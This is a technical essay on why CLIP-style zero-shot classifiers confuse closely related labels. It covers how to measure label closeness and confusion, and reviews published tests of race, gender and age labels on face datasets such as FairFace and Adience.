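For occupations, the best evidence comes from *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), an audit of a public collection of 400 million web images and their alt text. Of the 3,710 words for social roles, occupations and personal traits that the audit started with, only about 70% occurred in at least 100 captions. Each of the other 30% appeared in fewer than about one caption in four million (the bottom row of the table above). A label set with detailed job titles could easily include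 some of these rare words.

### From a label's words to one vector

A distinction in the captions affects the label vectors only if the text encoder preserves it. CLIP's tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare job title may split into pieces that it shares with unrelated words. The encoder is a transformer, a network in which each token's representation draws on those of other tokens, though in CLIP only on earlier ones. Only the marker at the end of the text can therefore draw on the whole label, and the encoder uses its output at that position as the vector for the entire text.

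"A photo of a nurse" and "a photo of a doctor" differ by only one word, so the whole difference between their vectors has to come from that word's influence on the final marker. In training, matching a caption to its image seldom depends so much on one word, because the caption's other words usually identify the image too. Kamath and colleagues report that several earlier researchers blamed such failures on a contrastive task that is too easy, and made it harder by adding near-identical wrong captions to each batch.

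CLIP also makes little use of word order. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) gives the example of a picture with an orange square and a blue triangle. A model that matches it to "an orange triangle and a blue square" has recognised the words but not which colour belongs to which shape. The paper confirms that CLIP treats text this way when comparing it with images. According to the title, CLIP does not do this within a single modality, so the text vectors may hold information that the comparison with images does not use.

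*Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) provides similar evidence. It trained small classifiers to distinguish CLIP's text vectors for captions such as "a person who looks at a cat on a screen" and "a cat who looks at a person on a screen". Classifiers that could use nonlinear patterns beat chance by about 10% and did better than linear ones. A zero-shot classifier can use only the inner product, so it can make little use of a distinction stored nonlinearly. Word order would matter for labels such as "a nurse helping a doctor" and "a doctor helping a nurse", though it hardly matters for one-word labels.

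### Different captions with nearly equal vectors

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, looked for texts that CLIP places too close together. They compared every pair of captions in two collections and kept those with very similar CLIP vectors but clearly different vectors in a language model trained on text alone. COCO's 617,000 captions yielded 2.1 million such pairs. GPT-4 then sorted a sample into 14 types of failure and wrote 82 new pairs for each type. Tong and colleagues counted a new pair as a failure if its cosine was above 0.88, because image generators tended to draw indistinguishable pictures for pairs above that threshold.

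In one of the 14 types, the paired sentences differ in whether the subject is a man or a woman, an adult or a child, or a human or an animal. The new pairs of this type had an average cosine similarity of 0.875, and 62% were above the threshold. When another language model, Claude, described the failure, the figures rose to 0.923 and 82%, so they depend a good deal on how the sentences are written. Negation was worse, with an average of 0.952 and every pair above the threshold.

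The modality gap makes these raw cosines hard to interpret on their own, but they can be roughly compared with those of near-synonym pairs in the same experiment, which averaged 0.887. Changing the subject's gender or age moved the vector only slightly more than swapping one word for a similar one, which nearly meets the definition of a near collision. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets contain different sentences and GPT-4 wrote the near-synonym pairs to require different pictures. Tong and colleagues also used full sentences such as "A man in a white shirt is walking across the street", in which most words stay the same, so short labels may be further apart. They did not test whether CLIP could still sort images by the small differences.

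Newer models have a similar problem with long captions. *Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) examined Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for longer texts, and found pairs of captions for different images, such as two sports cars or two white horses, with cosines between 0.93 and 0.97. The standard loss doesn't treat such pairs specially, so the paper proposes a loss that gives wrong captions more weight the closer they are to the right one.

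### How closely CLIP follows its training data

If the ideal score describes real training, counts from the captions should predict a trained model's scores. Girrbach and colleagues tested this for gender. They used an automatic classifier to label the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated the share of images showing women among those whose captions contained the word, leaving out images with both men and women. Then, in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, they measured how much more similar the word's text vector was to images of women than to images of men.

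Girrbach and colleagues found that a linear fit predicting the second number from the first explained between 57% and 71% of the variation, depending on which photographs they used to test the model. The fit was best on images from LAION-400M itself, and the trend held across 12 CLIP models. They summarise this as explaining 60–70% of gender bias. Curved fits explained one to three percentage points more.

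This is the best large-scale evidence for the co-occurrence account, but it is a correlation, not an experiment that changed the captions and retrained the model. It also concerns how each label relates to gender, not the distance between labels. Two jobs with the same share of women would lean equally towards one gender but could differ in everything else. But where gender is the main visible difference between two jobs, the result suggests that the model will use it.

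The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few of the categories occurred with images of people who don't appear white. About 28% of the detected people were labelled White, roughly four times as many as were labelled Black, the next largest group, and over half had no clear label. The shortage of examples also limits what CLIP can learn about non-white groups.

### Why a larger text encoder may not help

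A larger text encoder can represent finer differences between words, but it can also lower zero-shot accuracy. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) combined five sizes of image encoder with six sizes of text encoder, from 3 to 145 million parameters. They trained all 30 combinations on two web datasets, of about 3 million and 12 million image-caption pairs. For most image encoders, zero-shot accuracy rose with the size of the text encoder up to a point and then fell. The fall was largest on fine-grained tasks, where the classes are closely related.

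The accuracy of linear probes on the image vectors showed no such fall, so the image encoders had not lost the information. As the text encoder grew, the text vectors spread out more evenly, by a standard measure, while images and their matching captions moved further apart. Classification was therefore worse when texts were further apart. The difference vectors between labels may have become longer while pointing in less useful directions, but Char and colleagues did not measure this, and they treat the geometry as a symptom rather than a proven cause.

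Char and colleagues attribute the fall in zero-shot accuracy to overfitting, since larger text encoders kept improving on the training captions. Results with stronger weight decay, which penalizes large parameter values, support this explanation. Applying it to the text encoder alone raised one affected model's average score by 2.3 percentage points to 39.3%, above the best model with the same image encoder and a smaller text encoder. Across the affected models, this change brought images and captions closer together and usually left the text vectors less spread out. The training sets were far smaller than CLIP's 400 million pairs, and Char and colleagues expect the best size for a text encoder to grow with more and cleaner data.

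## How to measure the closeness and confusion of labels

Closeness and confusion need separate measurements because close label vectors don't always harm the classifier, and it can also confuse groups whose labels are far apart. Measuring closeness requires only the text encoder, so a user can check a label set in seconds, before collecting any images. Measuring confusion requires images whose groups are known.

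### Raw cosine

The obvious measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of the two label vectors, but CLIP gives high values even to texts that have little in common. Goodge, Hooi and Ng (2024), in *When Text and Images Don't Mix*, compared the labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as "airplane" and "cat", with 1,850 names of ImageNet classes. The average cosine was around 0.75, even though most of these names have nothing to do with any given label. The cosine between images and their correct labels was only about 0.25.

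Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) provide an example closer to labels for people. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, they studied how vision models classify everyday objects that happen to look like faces. They measured the cosine between the phrase "a face" and each of their five label texts in a smaller CLIP model (ViT-B/32) and a larger one (ViT-L/14).

| Label text | Cosine with "a face", smaller model | Cosine with "a face", larger model |
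|---|---|---|
| a human face | 0.946 | 0.915 |
| an animal face | 0.917 | 0.869 |
| an alien / monster / unrealistic creature face | 0.893 | 0.823 |
| a cartoon / emoji / animated character face | 0.875 | 0.789 |
| none of the above | 0.845 | 0.783 |

In the smaller model, "none of the above" has a cosine of 0.845 with "a face", although it doesn't mention faces. In the larger model, the text about alien faces has a cosine of only 0.823. A cutoff of 0.83 for both models would therefore count the unrelated pair as close and the related pair as distant.

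Distances between texts don't reliably follow meaning. *CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko and colleagues, 2025), a paper on removing concepts from image generators, reports that "dog" is closer to "cat" (0.419) and "pig" (0.466) in CLIP's text space than to "service dog" (0.533) and "guide dog" (0.539), even though service dogs and guide dogs are dogs. For vectors of length 1, these distances correspond to cosines of 0.91, 0.89, 0.86 and 0.85. One possible reason "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "guide dog" is that "dog" and "cat" are both single words. If so, some of the distance between race labels such as "Black" and "Southeast Asian" may also come from the number of words.

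### Centred cosine

Raw cosines between label vectors are high because all text vectors share a large component. Centring removes this component by subtracting the average vector of a large and varied set of reference texts from each label vector. The cosine between the centred vectors is easier to interpret.

Suppose two label vectors have a shared part with a squared length of 0.9, and each has a remainder with a squared length of 0.1 at right angles to the shared part. If the two remainders are also at right angles to each other, only the shared part contributes to the inner product, so the raw cosine is 0.90. If the average of the reference texts equals the shared part, subtracting it leaves only the remainders, and the centred cosine is 0. In this case, the high raw cosine comes entirely from what the labels share with texts in general.

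A rough conversion is possible when both labels are about as close to the reference texts as those texts are to one another. If the typical cosine among them is m, a raw cosine of c becomes

centred cosine ≈ (c − m) / (1 − m).

With m = 0.75, the level Goodge and colleagues found, a raw cosine of 0.75 becomes 0, one of 0.90 becomes 0.6, and one of 0.95 becomes 0.8.

The reference texts should be a fixed list of a thousand or more varied phrases, not just the labels under test. If the average is taken over only two labels, it lies halfway between them, so their centred cosine is always −1. With seven labels, such as FairFace's race groups, the centred vectors add up to zero. If they have similar lengths, their cosines average about −1/6, whatever the labels are.

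The evidence that centring helps comes from models trained on text alone. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) found that removing a single shared direction improved results on a large benchmark of language tasks. Whitening, a more thorough correction that rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, made all five models compared worse, by 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared nineteen similarity measures on nineteen text encoders. Cosine did best when an encoder's vectors varied evenly across directions. When a few directions dominated, other measures beat cosine by about 20% on average, and removing those directions nearly eliminated the other measures' advantage. CLIP's text vectors also share a strong common component, so the result probably carries over, but neither paper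 tested CLIP.

Centring changes how we describe the labels, but not the classifier. Subtracting the same average from both vectors doesn't change their difference, so the labels in the example above are √0.2, or about 0.45, apart before and after. The centred cosine measures how much two labels have in common compared with other texts, but not whether the direction of their difference separates the images.

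### Comparison with rewordings

Researchers can test whether two labels nearly collide by writing several versions of each and comparing the distances between versions of the same label with the distance between the two labels.

In an invented example, "nurse" and "doctor" have a cosine of 0.95, while two wordings of "nurse" have a cosine of 0.93. The distance is √0.10 ≈ 0.32 between the jobs and √0.14 ≈ 0.37 between the wordings. The ratio is about 0.85, and any ratio below 1 counts as a near collision. Because both distances come from the same model, this test doesn't need a single cosine cutoff for all models.

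Tran and Rossetto use a similar ratio in their study of search queries. Their brittleness index is

log (instability × distance between different queries / distance between rewordings),

where instability measures how much the ranking of results changes after a rewording, and the distance between different queries is an average over all pairs. The index was highest for trivial edits such as punctuation, which barely move the vector but still change the ranking. Two shifts of the same length can therefore affect the scores very differently.

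The choice of rewordings strongly affects the result. *Diversity and Diffusion* (Marwood, Baluja and Alon, 2023) compared plain prompts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes with elaborate ones such as "ugly, extremely uncommon, slightly small size quail". It reports average cosines of 0.70 to 0.88 between prompts or averages of prompts. These figures appear to compare texts for the same class, since comparing the plain prompts with themselves gives exactly 1. Although the average was lowest, at 0.70, between elaborate and plain prompts, 98.8% of the elaborate prompts were still closer to the plain prompt for their own class than to any other. If the test used rewordings this loose, almost any two labels would count as a near collision. Its rewordings should keep the meaning and resemble what a user might write, such as a synonym or a different template.

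They should also be tested on the model in question, because newer models aren't necessarily less sensitive to wording. When *CLIP Is Shortsighted* swapped the first two sentences of long image descriptions, retrieval got worse in all four models tested, and SigLIP 2 had the largest drop, 8.5%.

Changing the template can also make the problem look worse than it is. Replacing "a photo of" with "a picture of" may move both label vectors by about the same amount in the same direction. The difference between them then barely changes, and the classifier works as before, even if each vector moved further than the distance between the two. A more direct check is to compute the difference vector for each template and take the cosine between each pair of these vectors. Values near 1 mean the difference vector points in nearly the same direction for every template, while values near 0 mean its direction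 depends mostly on the wording.

#### A published test with captions

*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) applies the comparison with rewordings to whole captions. Each image comes with two correct captions in different words and a wrong caption that shares most of its words with one of them. The text-only part tests whether the text encoder places the two correct captions closer to each other than to the wrong one. The part with images tests whether the model scores both correct captions as closer to the image than the wrong one.

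*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) reports that CLIP passed the text-only part of the test in 60.5% of cases where the wrong caption had one element replaced, and in 25.9% of cases where it had two elements swapped. With images, the pass rates were 69.5% and 45.7%. CLIP could therefore often pick the right captions for an image even when comparing the text vectors alone gave the wrong ranking.

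The two results can also move in opposite directions. One CLIP model that Peleg and colleagues fine-tuned passed 61.5% of the swap cases with images, up from 45.7%, while its text-only result fell from 25.9% to 23.1%. A user who looked only at the text vectors would have thought the model had got worse. Short labels may behave differently from captions, but this is a good reason not to choose a model or a repair by text distances alone.

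### Text uniformity

Text uniformity describes the spread of a whole label set in one number. Ren and colleagues compute it as

U = ln [ average of exp(−2 |tᵢ − tⱼ|²) ],

where the average runs over pairs of text vectors. If all the vectors are identical, U is 0, and it becomes more negative as they spread out. If every pair had the same cosine c, U would equal −4(1 − c), which gives a way to read the values.

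On the labels of CIFAR-100, CLIP's ViT-B/32 model had a text uniformity of −0.96, the value it would have if every pair of labels had a cosine of 0.76. This is close to the 0.75 that Goodge and colleagues found with other labels and a different CLIP model. SLIP and DeCLIP, two CLIP variants whose training also compares items within one modality, had uniformities of −2.86 and −2.96, which correspond to cosines of roughly 0.3.

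More evenly spread labels did not guarantee better classification. Ren and colleagues measured accuracy within groups of five related classes, such as five kinds of insect. SLIP reached 63.9%, compared with 79.7% for a CLIP model with an image encoder of the same size. DeCLIP reached 78.7%, close to the 78.0% of the corresponding CLIP model. SLIP had less training data, so the comparison doesn't show that spreading out the labels lowered accuracy. But SLIP's images were also further from their own labels, which uniformity doesn't measure. CoOp, a form of prompt tuning, had the most spread-out labels (uniformity −3.16) and the highest accuracy (83.6%), and it also brought labels closer to their images.

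Uniformity can also hide a collision. A set of 100 labels has 4,950 pairs, so one identical pair hardly changes the average. Listing the closest pairs is a better way to find collisions.

### Recall and the confusion matrix

When the images are labelled, the most useful record is a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true group and a column for each predicted label. The example below uses invented counts for a classifier with three labels and 100 images of each group.

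| Images of group | Labelled A | Labelled B | Labelled C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 61 | 34 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 90 |

Dividing each group's correct predictions by its row total gives a recall of 88% for A, 34% for B and 90% for C. The overall accuracy of 71% doesn't reveal that the classifier gets most B images wrong. The matrix also shows that 61 of the 66 misclassified B images were labeled as A.

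The columns show how often an assigned label is correct. Of the 47 images labelled B, 34 (72%) show group B, but only 88 of the 153 labelled A (58%) show group A. In this example, label B is fairly reliable but rare, and the classifier gives label A to many images of group B.

The pattern of errors narrows down the cause. If A and B have identical vectors and the user listed A first, column B will be empty. An offset, like the one in the invented matrix, sends many B images to A but only a few A images to B. If A and B images go to each other's labels about equally often, the likely causes are a difference direction that doesn't separate the groups or image vectors that lack the information. A linear probe can help tell these two causes apart, but the matrix can't.

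Overall accuracy hides failing groups in real tests too. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, found ten ImageNet classes with 0% recall in a CLIP model with 64.1% overall accuracy. ImageNet's usual test set has 1,000 classes of equal size, so failing completely on ten of them lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

To make such failures visible, Shao and colleagues report the average recall of the k worst classes. The table gives their results for the same model (ViT-B/16) with different prompts.

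| Prompts | Overall accuracy | Average recall of the 10 worst classes | Average recall of the 100 worst classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 64.1% | 0.0% | 14.7% |
| "A photo of a {label}." | 66.8% | 3.2% | 20.9% |
| Average of many templates | 68.2% | 1.2% | 21.3% |

Averaging many templates raised overall accuracy but lowered the average recall of the ten worst classes from 3.2% to 1.2%, so choosing prompts by overall accuracy would have hurt the worst classes. With the single template, a larger model had higher overall accuracy but slightly lower average recall on its ten worst classes, at 2.8%. A report on a classifier with only a few labels, such as FairFace's seven race groups, can list the recall for each one instead of averaging the worst.

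### Score margins

Recall counts an image as right or wrong but doesn't show how close the decision was. The score margin measures this as the image's similarity to the correct label minus its similarity to the highest-scoring wrong label. The margin is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong, so the share of images with a positive margin equals the accuracy.

On 15 classes of CIFAR-100, Ren and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.20 between images and labels, and 0.26 between images and their correct labels. The gap is this large partly because the average includes many labels that are easy to reject. The median margin over the highest-scoring wrong label is only the 0.005 mentioned earlier. With two labels, a margin of that size gives the higher-scoring label a probability of 62%. Adding labels can lower margins but never raise them, because each margin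 is measured against the highest-scoring wrong label.

Margins are more informative than average similarities, but they also shrink when two labels move closer together, even if no prediction changes. A small median margin suggests that new labels or small changes in wording could reverse predictions, but it isn't evidence that the current predictions are wrong.

### The Class-wise Matching Margin

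Shao and colleagues developed a version of the margin for whole classes, the Class-wise Matching Margin (CMM). For each class i, take all the images that show it and average their similarity to label j:

Hᵢⱼ = (1/nᵢ) Σ v·tⱼ, summed over the nᵢ images of class i.

The CMM is the average similarity to the correct label minus the highest average similarity to any wrong one:

CMMᵢ = Hᵢᵢ − max Hᵢⱼ, over all j other than i.

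A low or negative CMM means that the classifier probably confuses the class with another, and the label j with the highest average is the main rival. Shao and colleagues tested more than 200 prompt templates on eight datasets and found that the average CMM of the worst tenth of classes was roughly proportional to the accuracy on the worst classes. CMM can therefore help in choosing between templates.

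Because the inner product is linear, Hᵢᵢ − Hᵢⱼ equals the inner product of class i's average image vector with (tᵢ − tⱼ). The CMM therefore measures how far a group's average image lies on the correct side of the boundary. In the earlier invented example, where the two labels have a cosine of 0.98, the CMM is 0.006 for group A (recall 93.3%) and −0.002 for group B (recall 30.9%). At a cosine of 0.9998, the values shrink to 0.0006 and −0.0002, although the recalls stay the same. Dividing by the standard deviation of the score differences removes this dependence on label closeness and gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both cases. Without this step, comparing CMM values between different models or prompts can mislead.

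The CMM also misses confusion that is spread over several labels. Suppose every image of a class scores 0.26 on the correct label, 0.28 on one of three wrong labels, and 0.20 on the other two, with each wrong label scoring highest for a third of the images. Every prediction is wrong, but each wrong label averages only 0.227, so the CMM looks healthy at 0.033. The measure is better suited to confusion between two particular labels, where the same wrong label repeatedly scores highest.

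In practice, Shao and colleagues calculate the CMM from the classifier's own predictions so that they don't need labelled images. This is a risky way to find collisions. If two labels collide exactly, one of them receives no predictions, so there are no images to calculate its CMM from. Images that the classifier confuses also count towards the wrong class. A test of demographic labels should use annotations that don't come from the classifier being tested.

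### What similarity histograms cannot diagnose

*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, CVPR 2026) shows that a model doesn't necessarily separate classes badly when the cosine similarities of image pairs from the same class overlap with those of pairs from different classes. Some researchers judge models by this overlap, using a histogram with one curve for each kind of pair.

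A dataset of dogs and cats gives a simple example. CLIP often scores a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat as more similar than two pictures of the same animal, and the score distributions for same-animal and different-animal pairs overlap heavily. Yet the same model classifies the pictures with 99.6% accuracy when it compares them with the label texts. The similarity between two images also reflects pose, background and lighting, whereas the classifier uses only the direction in the embedding space that separates "dog" from "cat".

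Earlier researchers had attributed the overlap to CLIP's training, which never compares two images directly. To test this, Herzog and Wang compared SigLIP, which also learns only from image-text pairs, with SigLIP 2, whose training includes an additional objective for images alone. The two models' histograms were almost identical, as were their histograms comparing image-image with image-text similarities, which show the modality gap. So neither kind of histogram can show that the lack of direct comparisons between images harms a model.

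Which similarities matter depends on the task. Herzog and Wang kept only the directions in which texts naming ImageNet classes vary most, then searched for images of the same class. This raised the average score from 41.6 to 49.0 out of 100 for a small CLIP model, and from 58.6 to 64.4 for SigLIP 2. But the same step made a CLIP model's results worse when searching for driving scenes with the same weather or time of day. A set of portraits could likewise be easy to sort by gender but hard to sort by age, and a single histogram of their similarities would not show the difference.

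Histograms of image-text similarities have a related weakness because they pool scores from different images. Ren and colleagues found a large overlap between the scores of correct and incorrect pairs, but some of it may be harmless. Goodge and colleagues observed that some images are more similar to texts in general than others are. For example, one image might score 0.30 on its correct label and 0.28 on a wrong one, while another scores 0.24 and 0.22. The first image's wrong label scores higher than the second image's correct label, but the classifier gets both images right. Score margins avoid this problem because they compare labels within a single image.

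### What a test report should state

A figure such as "CLIP recognises 70% of faces" means little without the model and the exact prompts. In the face study by Chen and colleagues, the smaller CLIP model labelled 70.6% of 500 photographs of real faces as human with one set of five label texts and 97.2% with another. With the first set, it labelled most of the rest as alien faces. On 400 pictures of face-like objects, rewording the labels changed between 23% and 64% of the two CLIP models' answers.

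The report should identify the exact version of the model and print every prompt word for word, including the template and any texts whose vectors the tester averaged. It should also state how the software cleaned the text and how precisely it stored the scores, because either can produce ties.

The complete label set matters as much as the wording of any one label, because each label competes with all the others. Catch-all labels need particular care. When Chen and colleagues scrambled the face-like pictures and offered "none of the above" as a label, the smaller model assigned it to only 0.5% of them. When they used more concrete texts for every category, including "household objects without a face", the model assigned 62% to the catch-all category.

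The report should give the number of images in each group, who assigned the group labels, and how. A recall of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points when measured on 20 images, and about 3 points when measured on 1,000. Small groups are often of most interest, and without the counts a reader can't tell a real difference in recall from chance.

The results should include the full confusion matrix, in counts rather than percentages. Readers can use it to calculate the recall of every group, the reliability of every label, and the overall accuracy for a population with a different mix of groups.

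## Race, gender and age labels: is the text or the image at fault?

When a CLIP-style model confuses two groups of people, the fault may lie in the label vectors or in the image vectors. Testers can usually tell which by comparing three classifiers on the same photographs. Researchers have made the full comparison for gender labels, but only parts of it for race and age.

### Three classifiers on the same images

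All three classifiers start from the same image vector v. They differ in how much the tester fits to labelled photographs.

1. Zero-shot: the score of label k is v·tₖ, and the tester fits nothing.
2. Refitted thresholds: the score is v·tₖ + bₖ. The label vectors stay the same, and the tester chooses one constant per label to make the average recall of the groups as high as possible.
3. Linear probe: the score is v·wₖ + bₖ. The tester fits the vector wₖ as well, so the label texts play no part.

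The tester then measures recall on photographs that played no part in the fitting.

If new thresholds remove most of the errors, an offset caused them. If the linear probe does much better still, the image vectors separate the groups, but the direction between the label vectors separates them poorly. If even the probe fails, better wording is unlikely to help, because a new prompt only supplies another vector tₖ, which the probe's training could already have found. The image encoder may have lost the information that distinguishes the groups, the photographs may never have contained it, or the group labels may be unreliable.

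A probe's accuracy can understate or overstate how much information about a group the image vectors contain. A probe on vectors of 512 numbers has hundreds of weights to fit, so with only a few dozen photographs of a group it may do badly even when the vectors contain the information. It may also do too well by learning how the photographs were collected instead of how the groups differ. Kärkkäinen and Joo stopped collecting pictures from the United States and Europe for FairFace once they had enough White faces from there, so a probe trained on FairFace could partly learn where a photograph comes from.

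### Gender from whole faces and from eyes

Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues ran all three classifiers on 11,299 photographs from Adience, a collection of gender-labeled smartphone pictures from Flickr. They tested whole faces and crops of the eye region with three CLIP models. For the eye crops, they wrote ten pairs of prompts, such as "a photograph of a male eye" and "a photograph of a female eye", and averaged the text vectors for each gender.

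They call the version with refitted thresholds "aligned", although the vectors are unchanged. They chose the threshold with the highest average recall on four fifths of the photographs, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test set. The table gives the results for one model, ViT-B/16.

| Classifier | Recall for men, eyes | Recall for women, eyes | Accuracy, eyes | Accuracy, whole faces |
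|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 97.7% | 49.8% | 72.4% | 94.1% |
| Refitted threshold | 81.6% | 77.8% | 79.7% | 94.0% |
| Trained on the text scores of all ten prompt pairs | 79.6% | 80.1% | 79.9% | 94.2% |
| Linear probe on the image vectors | 76.7% | 82.7% | 79.9% | 94.0% |

On the eye regions, the new threshold raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. The probe added only another 0.2, far less than the uncertainty of about three points on each figure, even though it received the vectors of the left and right eye separately while the text scores used their average. The difference direction between the male and female labels was therefore about as useful as any the probe could find, and the fault on the text side was an offset towards "male".

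The other two models showed the same pattern. ViT-L/14 rose from 75.6% to 85.3% with a new threshold and 85.9% with a probe. A ResNet-50 model rose from 64.6% to 76.4% with a new threshold and 76.3% with a probe.

With ViT-B/16, about a fifth of the answers for eye regions are wrong whichever classifier is used, so these errors come from the image side. Low resolution isn't the main reason. When Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues shrank whole-face photographs to a quarter of their size, recall for women was still higher than on full-size eye regions. Eyes may reveal less about gender than whole faces do. The best earlier result they found for Adience's eye regions was 83.3%, below the 86.2% of their best classifier.

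A new threshold may not transfer well to other people. The uncertainty on men's recall rose from less than one point to seven after refitting.

All three classifiers score about 94% on whole faces, so there is almost no room for better wording to improve the results. The study doesn't report the distance between the male and female label vectors, but if they nearly collide, that doesn't harm the predictions here.

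Gender labels work less well for children. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) tested fine-tuned CLIP models on FairFace using the AUC, which here is the chance that a random picture of one gender scores higher on that gender's label than a random picture of the other gender. An offset adds the same amount to every score, so it can't lower the AUC. Results still differed widely between age groups, most noticeably at ages 0–2 and 3–9. Gaps between races were smaller, with an AUC of about 95% for Black faces and 99.8% for White faces.

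The children's faces are probably harder to classify, whatever the label text. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a classifier on FairFace without any label texts, and on photographs from other sources it got gender right for 83.3% of children under ten and 97.5% of people aged 30 to 49. The recorded genders are also less certain for babies, since the annotators had to guess.

### CLIP's first results on FairFace

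In 2021, OpenAI tested CLIP on FairFace using the zero-shot classifier and a linear probe, but did not refit the thresholds. People still quote these results, though they are more than five years old.

| Classifier | Race, White faces | Race, all other faces | Gender, White faces | Gender, all other faces | Age, White faces | Age, all other faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 58.3% | 91.3% | 95.9% | 97.2% | 57.1% | 54.3% |
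| Linear probe | 93.4% | 92.8% | 96.5% | 97.7% | 63.8% | 63.1% |

Gender again needs no repair. The race figures are harder to read, because it isn't obvious what counted as a correct answer.

Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, take the 91.3% to mean that CLIP gave these faces their own FairFace label, such as Latino or Southeast Asian. That is hard to believe, because the classifier that Kärkkäinen and Joo trained on FairFace correctly labelled only 24.7% of Latino faces and 37.6% of Southeast Asian faces in photographs from Twitter, news media and protests. Those photographs came from new sources and may have been harder to classify, but the gap is very large.

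OpenAI's table groups the six categories as "Non-White", so the 91.3% figure more likely counts any of the six labels as correct. If so, a classifier that guessed at random among all seven labels would get 86% of these faces right and 14% of the White ones. CLIP's 91.3% on non-White faces would then be barely better than guessing, while its 58.3% on White faces would be far better. Neither number measures whether CLIP can tell Indian faces from Middle Eastern ones, for example.

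OpenAI also compared CLIP's probe with FairFace's own classifier, but the comparison is unfair to the FairFace classifier because separating four groups is harder than separating two. OpenAI reported that classifier's results as 93.7% for White faces and 75.4% for the others, and CLIP's probe seems to beat it easily on the second group. OpenAI believed that the classifier only separated White from non-White. The same two figures appear in Kärkkäinen and Joo's paper, and according to a note there, they merged the seven groups into four (White, Black, Asian and Indian).

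OpenAI's model card is another source of confusion. The version on Hugging Face's *clip vit base patch32* page reports accuracy of about 93% for race and 63% for age, which matches the probe results in the table. People who use the model zero-shot, as most do, should expect lower accuracy.

#### Offset or direction?

Comparing CLIP's own two rows is still useful if OpenAI scored both the same way. Recall for White faces rises from 58.3% with the label texts to 93.4% with a probe. The image vectors therefore contained the information, but classifying with the label texts did not use it.

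A rough calculation suggests that an offset was only part of the problem. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, recalls of 58.3% and 91.3% would imply a recall of about 78% for both groups at the best single threshold. The probe reached 93% for both. The same calculation, applied to the zero-shot recalls for the eye regions in Adience, gives values three to seven points above those that Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues measured, so 78% is probably too high. Most of the remaining gap would then come from a poor difference direction, though some may come from the probe's use of clues about where the photographs were taken.

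Wolfe and colleagues found that the word "White" was a likely source of the trouble. They took photographs of people who self-identified as Black, Asian or Latino and blended each, in 21 steps, into a photograph of someone who self-identified as White. They then used a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, to measure how similar each image was to the labels.

As the faces in the series for men changed from Black to White, similarity to the Black label changed, but average similarity to the White label hardly moved and stayed close to that for a label that said only "person". Across all the series, scores for "White" and "person" had correlations of 0.60 to 0.82, compared with 0.11 to 0.40 for the other races and "person". This is consistent with how seldom caption writers mention that someone is white.

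So when CLIP chooses between "Black" and "White", nearly all the useful information comes from the Black label. The White label's score mostly acts as a fixed threshold for the Black label's score, and an offset can easily make that threshold too high or too low. Among images halfway between Black and White, the model scored the minority label higher for 69.7% of the women but only 53.8% of the men. Among images halfway between Asian and White, it did so for 89.1% of the women and showed no such preference for the men. A threshold that suited the men would therefore not suit the women. These percentages show where the boundary lies. They aren't error rates, because a halfway image has no correct label.

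#### Age

For age, CLIP is seven to nine percentage points less accurate with label texts than with the probe. But the probe is only about 63% accurate, and FairFace's own classifier about 60%, so most of the errors remain even when no label text is used.

The age bands explain much of this. If someone guessed ages without bias, but with errors that had a standard deviation of five years, only about 61% of the guesses would land in the right ten-year band, because many people are within a few years of a boundary. A classifier can therefore estimate age very well and still score no better. Counting how often a prediction is more than one band off would separate serious errors from these near misses.

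#### A missing label

OpenAI also ran CLIP with separate labels for men and women of each of seven races, plus three crime-related labels, such as "thief", and four non-human ones, such as "animal". CLIP gave 4.9% of 10,000 FairFace images a non-human label. The share was about 14% for images of Black people and below 8% for every other race.

Among children aged 3 to 9, 35.0% received a crime-related or non-human label. When OpenAI added the label "child", the share fell to 4.3%. The image vectors and existing label vectors stayed the same, but the pictures of children now had a fitting label. When a model gives a group an absurd label, it therefore makes sense to check for a missing label before blaming the distance between labels or the image encoder.

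### Newer tests of race labels

In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the image vectors of 41 models. Despite the "zero-shot" in the title, their race and gender tests used no label texts, so they correspond to the linear probe. The best classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors were about 95% accurate on four ethnic groups and 99.9% accurate on gender.

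The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because 76% of the people in the ethnicity data belong to one group, "Caucasian Latin", and labelling everyone that way would score 76%. Three of the classifiers presumably did this with an image encoder from the original version of SAM, since they scored exactly 76.00%. If a probe on CLIP's vectors recognised 99% of the largest group, an overall accuracy of 95% would mean that it recognised about 82% of people in the other three groups combined. As its name suggests, the largest group combines people whom FairFace would label either White or Latino, so the test leaves out one of the hardest distinctions.

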